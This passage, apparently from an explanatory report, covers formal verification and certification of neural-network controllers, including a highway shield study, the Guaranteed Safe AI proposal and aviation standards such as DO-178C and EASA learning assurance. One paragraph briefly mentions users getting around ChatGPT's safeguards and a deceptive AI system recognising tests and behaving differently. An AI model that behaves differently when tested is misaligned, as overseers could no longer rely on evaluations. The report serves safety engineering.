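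The network had learned to drive in a gentler world than the specification describes. In the simulator, front cars rarely brake hard, the controlled car's own brakes always deliver full power, and runs seem to start from only a small part of the permitted states. So Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network under harsher conditions, in which a car began an emergency stop with 15 per cent probability in each round. It completed 1,000 test runs with hard braking and no crash. The verifier nevertheless found thousands of unsafe regions:

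| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, usual traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Every run began in a state that the verifier had selected, so these crash counts are not crash rates. They do show that 1,000 clean tests can establish little.

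In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start, which the theorem rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator moves cars in short time steps and treats their speed as constant within each step. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, but if each step lasts a tenth of a second and uses the speed at its start, the simulated car needs 41. With steps a tenth as long, these crashes disappeared, while almost all of those caused by the network remained.

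The mismatch also weakened the protection. A shield of this type normally acts only while a plant monitor's check succeeds, but the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the check. They also had to allow for speeds outside the specified range, because the simulator occasionally produced them.

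They treated the proved model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the model followed the written specification, but they concede that the choice is not always so clear. Their own model covers only one neighbour and a single lane. For traffic further ahead, the network check assumes that each car is slower than the one in front of it.

### How far can guarantees reach?

Some researchers want to extend this style of proof to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a safety-critical AI system should come with a world model that describes its effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies the system against both. For the robot, the world model is the equation p′ = −v, the specification is the condition p ≥ 0, and the verifier is KeYmaera X. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention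 Agency, a public funder where Dalrymple works, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop such components.

They first argue that testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only if the system later meets similar conditions, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave differently. The highway study supports their argument, since only verification revealed how unsafe the second network was. They also cite civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

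Critics answer that the proof is only as good as the world model, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for strong guarantees. Even in the highway challenge, which involved a few cars on a straight road, the specification and simulator defined "brake" differently. Verifying an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company would require a model of human bodies and decisions, for which no reliable equations exist. A capable system is also most likely to cause harm in ways the model omits, because a plan whose harms fall outside the model can still pass verification.

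The best reply is that a model can be inaccurate as long as it includes every behavior that could occur. The highway proof allows everything that the other car's engine and brakes permit, without predicting what the driver will do. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of deliberate overestimate wherever feasible, and accept a bound on the probability of harm where certainty is out of reach. Testing also relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people inspect its assumptions.

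But an inclusive model reduces performance. The fixed shield described earlier was so cautious that its robot never learned to cross the river. A model that allowed for every way people might react to a piece of advice would rule out almost all advice. The limits in the model also have to be true, and the behaviour they describe can change. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would undermine an earlier test record. It would equally undermine a world model fitted to the earlier behaviour.

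The evidence so far favours the proponents for machines whose surroundings can be described by a few measurable quantities with limits that an engineer can defend, such as braking power or the rate at which a drug leaves the blood. It favours the critics for open-ended systems, because none of the closed-loop proofs described here has a plant with more than 12 state variables. AI has made proofs much easier to write, but if a proof assumes a false limit on braking power, making the proof longer does not correct that assumption.

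## What certification asks of the implemented network

A regulator has to accept the evidence that a neural network is safe before an aircraft with the network on board can carry passengers. Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for such evidence, and European regulators are extending them to learned components. In their drafts, they treat the step from the trained network to the implemented one as a separate task.

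### Tracing requirements to code

American and European regulators both accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. It has five levels based on the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety), and it requires more evidence for levels with more severe effects.

Developers start with high-level requirements, such as "the robot shall stop before the wall", and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They record which code implements which requirement, and justify or remove any code that has no requirement. They derive tests from the requirements, run them on the compiled program, and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests executed. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. At level A, developers must also check any instructions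 the compiler added that can't be traced to the source code.

DO-333, the 2011 formal-methods supplement, lets a proof replace some of these tests. The method must be sound, and the developer must justify its assumptions. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the proved property holds for the compiled code. Some tests on the target computer remain compulsory. Collins Aerospace (2019), an avionics manufacturer, likewise says that formal methods eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

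### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A network's code is a few loops that multiply and add, which a developer can easily trace to requirements. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which come from data. Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that neither a weight nor a line of the network's code represents a design choice traceable to a particular requirement.

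Structural coverage also stops being informative. The earlier faulty version of the robot's network, f(p) = ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − 2) + 0.1, is unsafe within 0.1 metres of the wall. A single test at p = 1 executes both branches of ReLU, because p is positive and p − 2 is negative. The network commands 1.1 metres per second, which is safe for half a second, so the test passes with 100 per cent coverage and misses the fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that one test case can fully cover larger networks too. In ordinary software, unexecuted code can reveal a forgotten requirement, but a gap in a network's training data leaves no unexecuted code to find.

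### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a process called learning assurance in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Under this process, developers control the data and the training as carefully as they would programming. They define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, and test the trained model on data not used in training.

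EASA then distinguishes this trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the target computer. These are the main objectives for getting from one to the other:

| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Set the tolerated difference between the two models' outputs, and limits on memory and worst-case execution time |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation, and check its effect on behaviour |
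| IMP-05 | Develop the software or hardware under the existing standards, such as DO-178C |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no step has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training and target platforms, such as their maths libraries |
| IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Evaluate performance, stability and robustness again on the inference model |

EASA allows developers to use optimisations such as fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution when implementing the model, provided any change in behaviour stays within the tolerance. Otherwise, the developer must return the change to the learning process and verify the model again. EASA acknowledges that existing hardware guidance is insufficient for graphics processors.

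The concept paper leaves open how strong the evidence for IMP-06 must be. EASA expects specific methods, "e.g. formal methods", to be necessary, but the paper also suggests that a developer could check that both models give the same results on the same test data, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

### How far may the two models differ?

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate the tolerance in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. Suppose a network's mean error may be at most 3 per cent and the trained model's is 2.8 per cent. If no output of the implemented model differs from the trained model's by more than 0.2 percentage points, the implementation meets the limit. They derive similar formulas for other measures of accuracy.

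They also define four levels of detail at which a developer can specify the network. The least detailed gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number format, the third adds the order of every operation, and the fourth adds the hardware unit that performs each operation, including whether it fuses multiplications with additions. When the implementation reproduces more of this detail, the models differ less and the developer has to keep less accuracy in reserve.

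This resembles the margin δ that Teuber and colleagues proved for their fixed-point controllers. Their δ holds for every input in the range, but Valot and colleagues compare the two models on a dataset, so even bit-identical outputs there do not rule out a difference on other inputs.

In a later study, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, follow the process down to avionics computers. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews add up conservative figures for the airframe, fuel and payload. The network instead estimates the weight from 14 measurements, such as speed and engine power, sampled over about 12 seconds of take-off. Valot and colleagues assume level C. Their requirements include:

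- a mean error below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight
- enough test data to be 99 per cent sure that the mean error in service is within a twentieth of the measured value
- a change of less than 0.001 in the scaled output when every input shifts by its smallest step
- no value outside its specified range at any layer
- an answer in under a millisecond
- outputs identical to the trained model's, bit for bit

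To meet the certification requirements, they changed the network. They replaced its sigmoid functions, whose exponentials take a lot of computation, with simple functions that clip values to between 0 and 1. They replaced its ReLU functions, whose outputs have no upper limit, with similar clipping functions to keep intermediate values bounded. They also store the weights in a separate data file, which DO-178C permits, so retraining does not change the certified code.

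The requirements on rounding and range apply to every permitted input, as in a proof, but the accuracy requirement limits only the average error. On a 5,000-kilogram helicopter, an estimator that is exact 99 times and wrong by 1,000 kilograms once has a mean error of 10 kilograms, well under the 150-kilogram limit. That one bad estimate could still matter to an alarm that relies on the weight.

### The rules in December 2026

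Europe does not yet have a finished rule for AI in aviation. In November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation regulation. EASA's status paper for a September conference (EASA, 2026) lists only the first notice. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. Comments closed on 12 August.

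The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has been working on it since 2019. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the standard's main objective for implementation is that the final hardware preserve the trained model's meaning. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a target of 31 December.

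According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D. EASA also excludes levels A and B for now. Today's airliner collision-avoidance software is level B, so neither would cover a neural replacement.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Its 2024 roadmap sets principles instead of detailed rules, and it limits initial approvals to networks that stop learning before deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes. It is level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA agreed in an issue paper on what evidence would count, including a description of the training data and test results.

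The FAA has also criticised ED-324 for emphasising the development process over the deployed product. It wants evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes. Unlike a proof about a network file, measurements on the real device would include the effects of its arithmetic and compiler, but they would cover only the inputs tried. In an FAA-sponsored report on an AI system that aligns aircraft with a runway, Paul, Prince and colleagues explore organising the evidence around general properties a product must have, instead of prescribed development steps.

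### Road vehicles

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. It grades these hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding, the reverse of aviation's order. For the two highest grades, it recommends but does not require formal verification of software units. A pedestrian detector can fail without such a fault because it learned too little, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach to these errors. It covers the data, the training and the deployed AI component, and requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. These standards are voluntary, though many manufacturers require their suppliers to follow them.

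### Formal methods on a bearing monitor

EASA and Collins tested how formal methods could support learning assurance in the ForMuLA project, whose report was published in April 2023. Their network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, and maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. EASA concludes that formal methods can help with several of its objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

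*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how to verify two properties of the network's estimate. A stability property limits how much the estimate may change when the measurements change slightly. A monotonicity property concerns how the estimate responds when an indicator of the bearing's condition moves steadily in one direction. Checking both properties for every possible input is too hard, so Kirov and colleagues require them only in a small region around each point of the test dataset. The verifier bounds the network's output over each region, much as interval propagation does, and simulation searches for counterexamples.

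The proofs therefore cover every input inside these regions but none between them. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work the question of how well the local results represent the global property. The quality of the data was assessed with statistical methods. The proofs also concern the trained network, so a developer would still have to satisfy IMP-06 for its implementation.

EASA named scalability as the main obstacle in 2023. Scalability has since become less of an obstacle for the bearing-life network, as the 2026 winner of VNN-COMP settled all of the competition's problems for it. EASA's concept paper nevertheless describes formal methods as limited to local evaluations. This is true for most networks with many inputs, but not for networks with few inputs, which include many controllers.

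Cofer describes a Boeing collision-avoidance network that Collins analysed with the verifier Marabou. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### Who verifies the verifier?

If a developer skips a test because a tool has proved the property, a bug in the tool can let a faulty network onto the aircraft. Aviation handles this through tool qualification, in which the developer shows that the tool is reliable enough for its use. The amount of work depends on what a mistake by the tool could do. A code generator is harder to qualify than a verifier because it can insert an error into the flight software, while a verifier can only fail to detect one.

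A tool needs no qualification if someone independently checks all of its output. EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools that aviation companies use. So if a network verifier or an AI agent produces a proof that a small program can check, the developer has to qualify only the checker. Most network verifiers produce no such proof, but a regulator has good reason to ask for one because software verifiers have returned wrong verdicts.

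The training software is much larger than any verifier. EASA would require developers to qualify the training software only if they claim that the training process itself guarantees a safe model. Developers usually avoid this requirement by treating the finished weights as untrusted and verifying them directly.

### Combining proofs, tests and monitors

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three components: claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. For the robot that can reverse, the claim "the robot never hits the wall" could rest on the following:

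| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The control envelope is safe, even with output errors up to δ | Proof in KeYmaera X |
| The network stays within the envelope despite those errors | Network verifier |
| Rounding and motor error together stay below δ | Proved bound for the code, measurements of the motor |
| A new decision arrives at least every T seconds | Execution-time analysis, and a timer that reverses the robot if a decision is late |
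| The sensor's error stays within the assumed limit | Tests in the corridor |

Writing the argument down shows where the proofs depend on tests. If the corridor tests support the sensor limit with 99 per cent confidence, the proofs that rely on that limit cannot by themselves raise confidence in the main claim above 99 per cent. Writing the argument down also prevents the full δ from being allotted to both rounding and motor error, which have to share it.

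The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* describes formal verification as "irrefutable evidence" that a model satisfies its formal properties. That evidence supports only one row of the table, and the code and timing need separate evidence.

Lee and colleagues argue that modern AI undermines traditional safety cases, because a system's abilities emerge only after training and a supplier may update the model without notice. This is a serious problem for products built on large language models, but much less so for a small controller whose weights stay fixed after approval.

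### Should regulators require proof?

Supporters of a requirement can point to the limits of testing. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, a fleet would have to fly about 3 billion hours without such a failure, equivalent to more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The highway network still had thousands of unsafe regions after passing 1,000 test runs.

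Opponents reply that conventional avionics has a very good record without compulsory proofs. Its developers combine testing with redundancy and careful processes. They add that nobody can write down the property to prove for a network that processes camera images, so a strict requirement would either ban the network or reward proofs about tiny changes to known images. A backup system, they argue, can protect against mistakes that no specification anticipated.

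Cofer proposes that black-box testing against requirements would be enough for networks at level D. Under the same proposal, networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be certified up to level A, but developers would have to justify that the networks have no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Complex vision networks could not yet meet that standard.

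This division is sensible, and the time a proof takes is now a weak objection to requiring one for the simple networks. Teuber and colleagues needed less than three hours per network to choose the number formats and complete the proof. Where a monitor protects a complex network, the same requirement can apply to the monitor, which is far smaller. But the requirement would have to specify that the proof must cover the implemented network or monitor. Otherwise a developer could comply with a proof about an ONNX file and leave the rounding, the compiler and the deadline to a few tests. Regulators have not settled such details. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guideline yet specifies which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.
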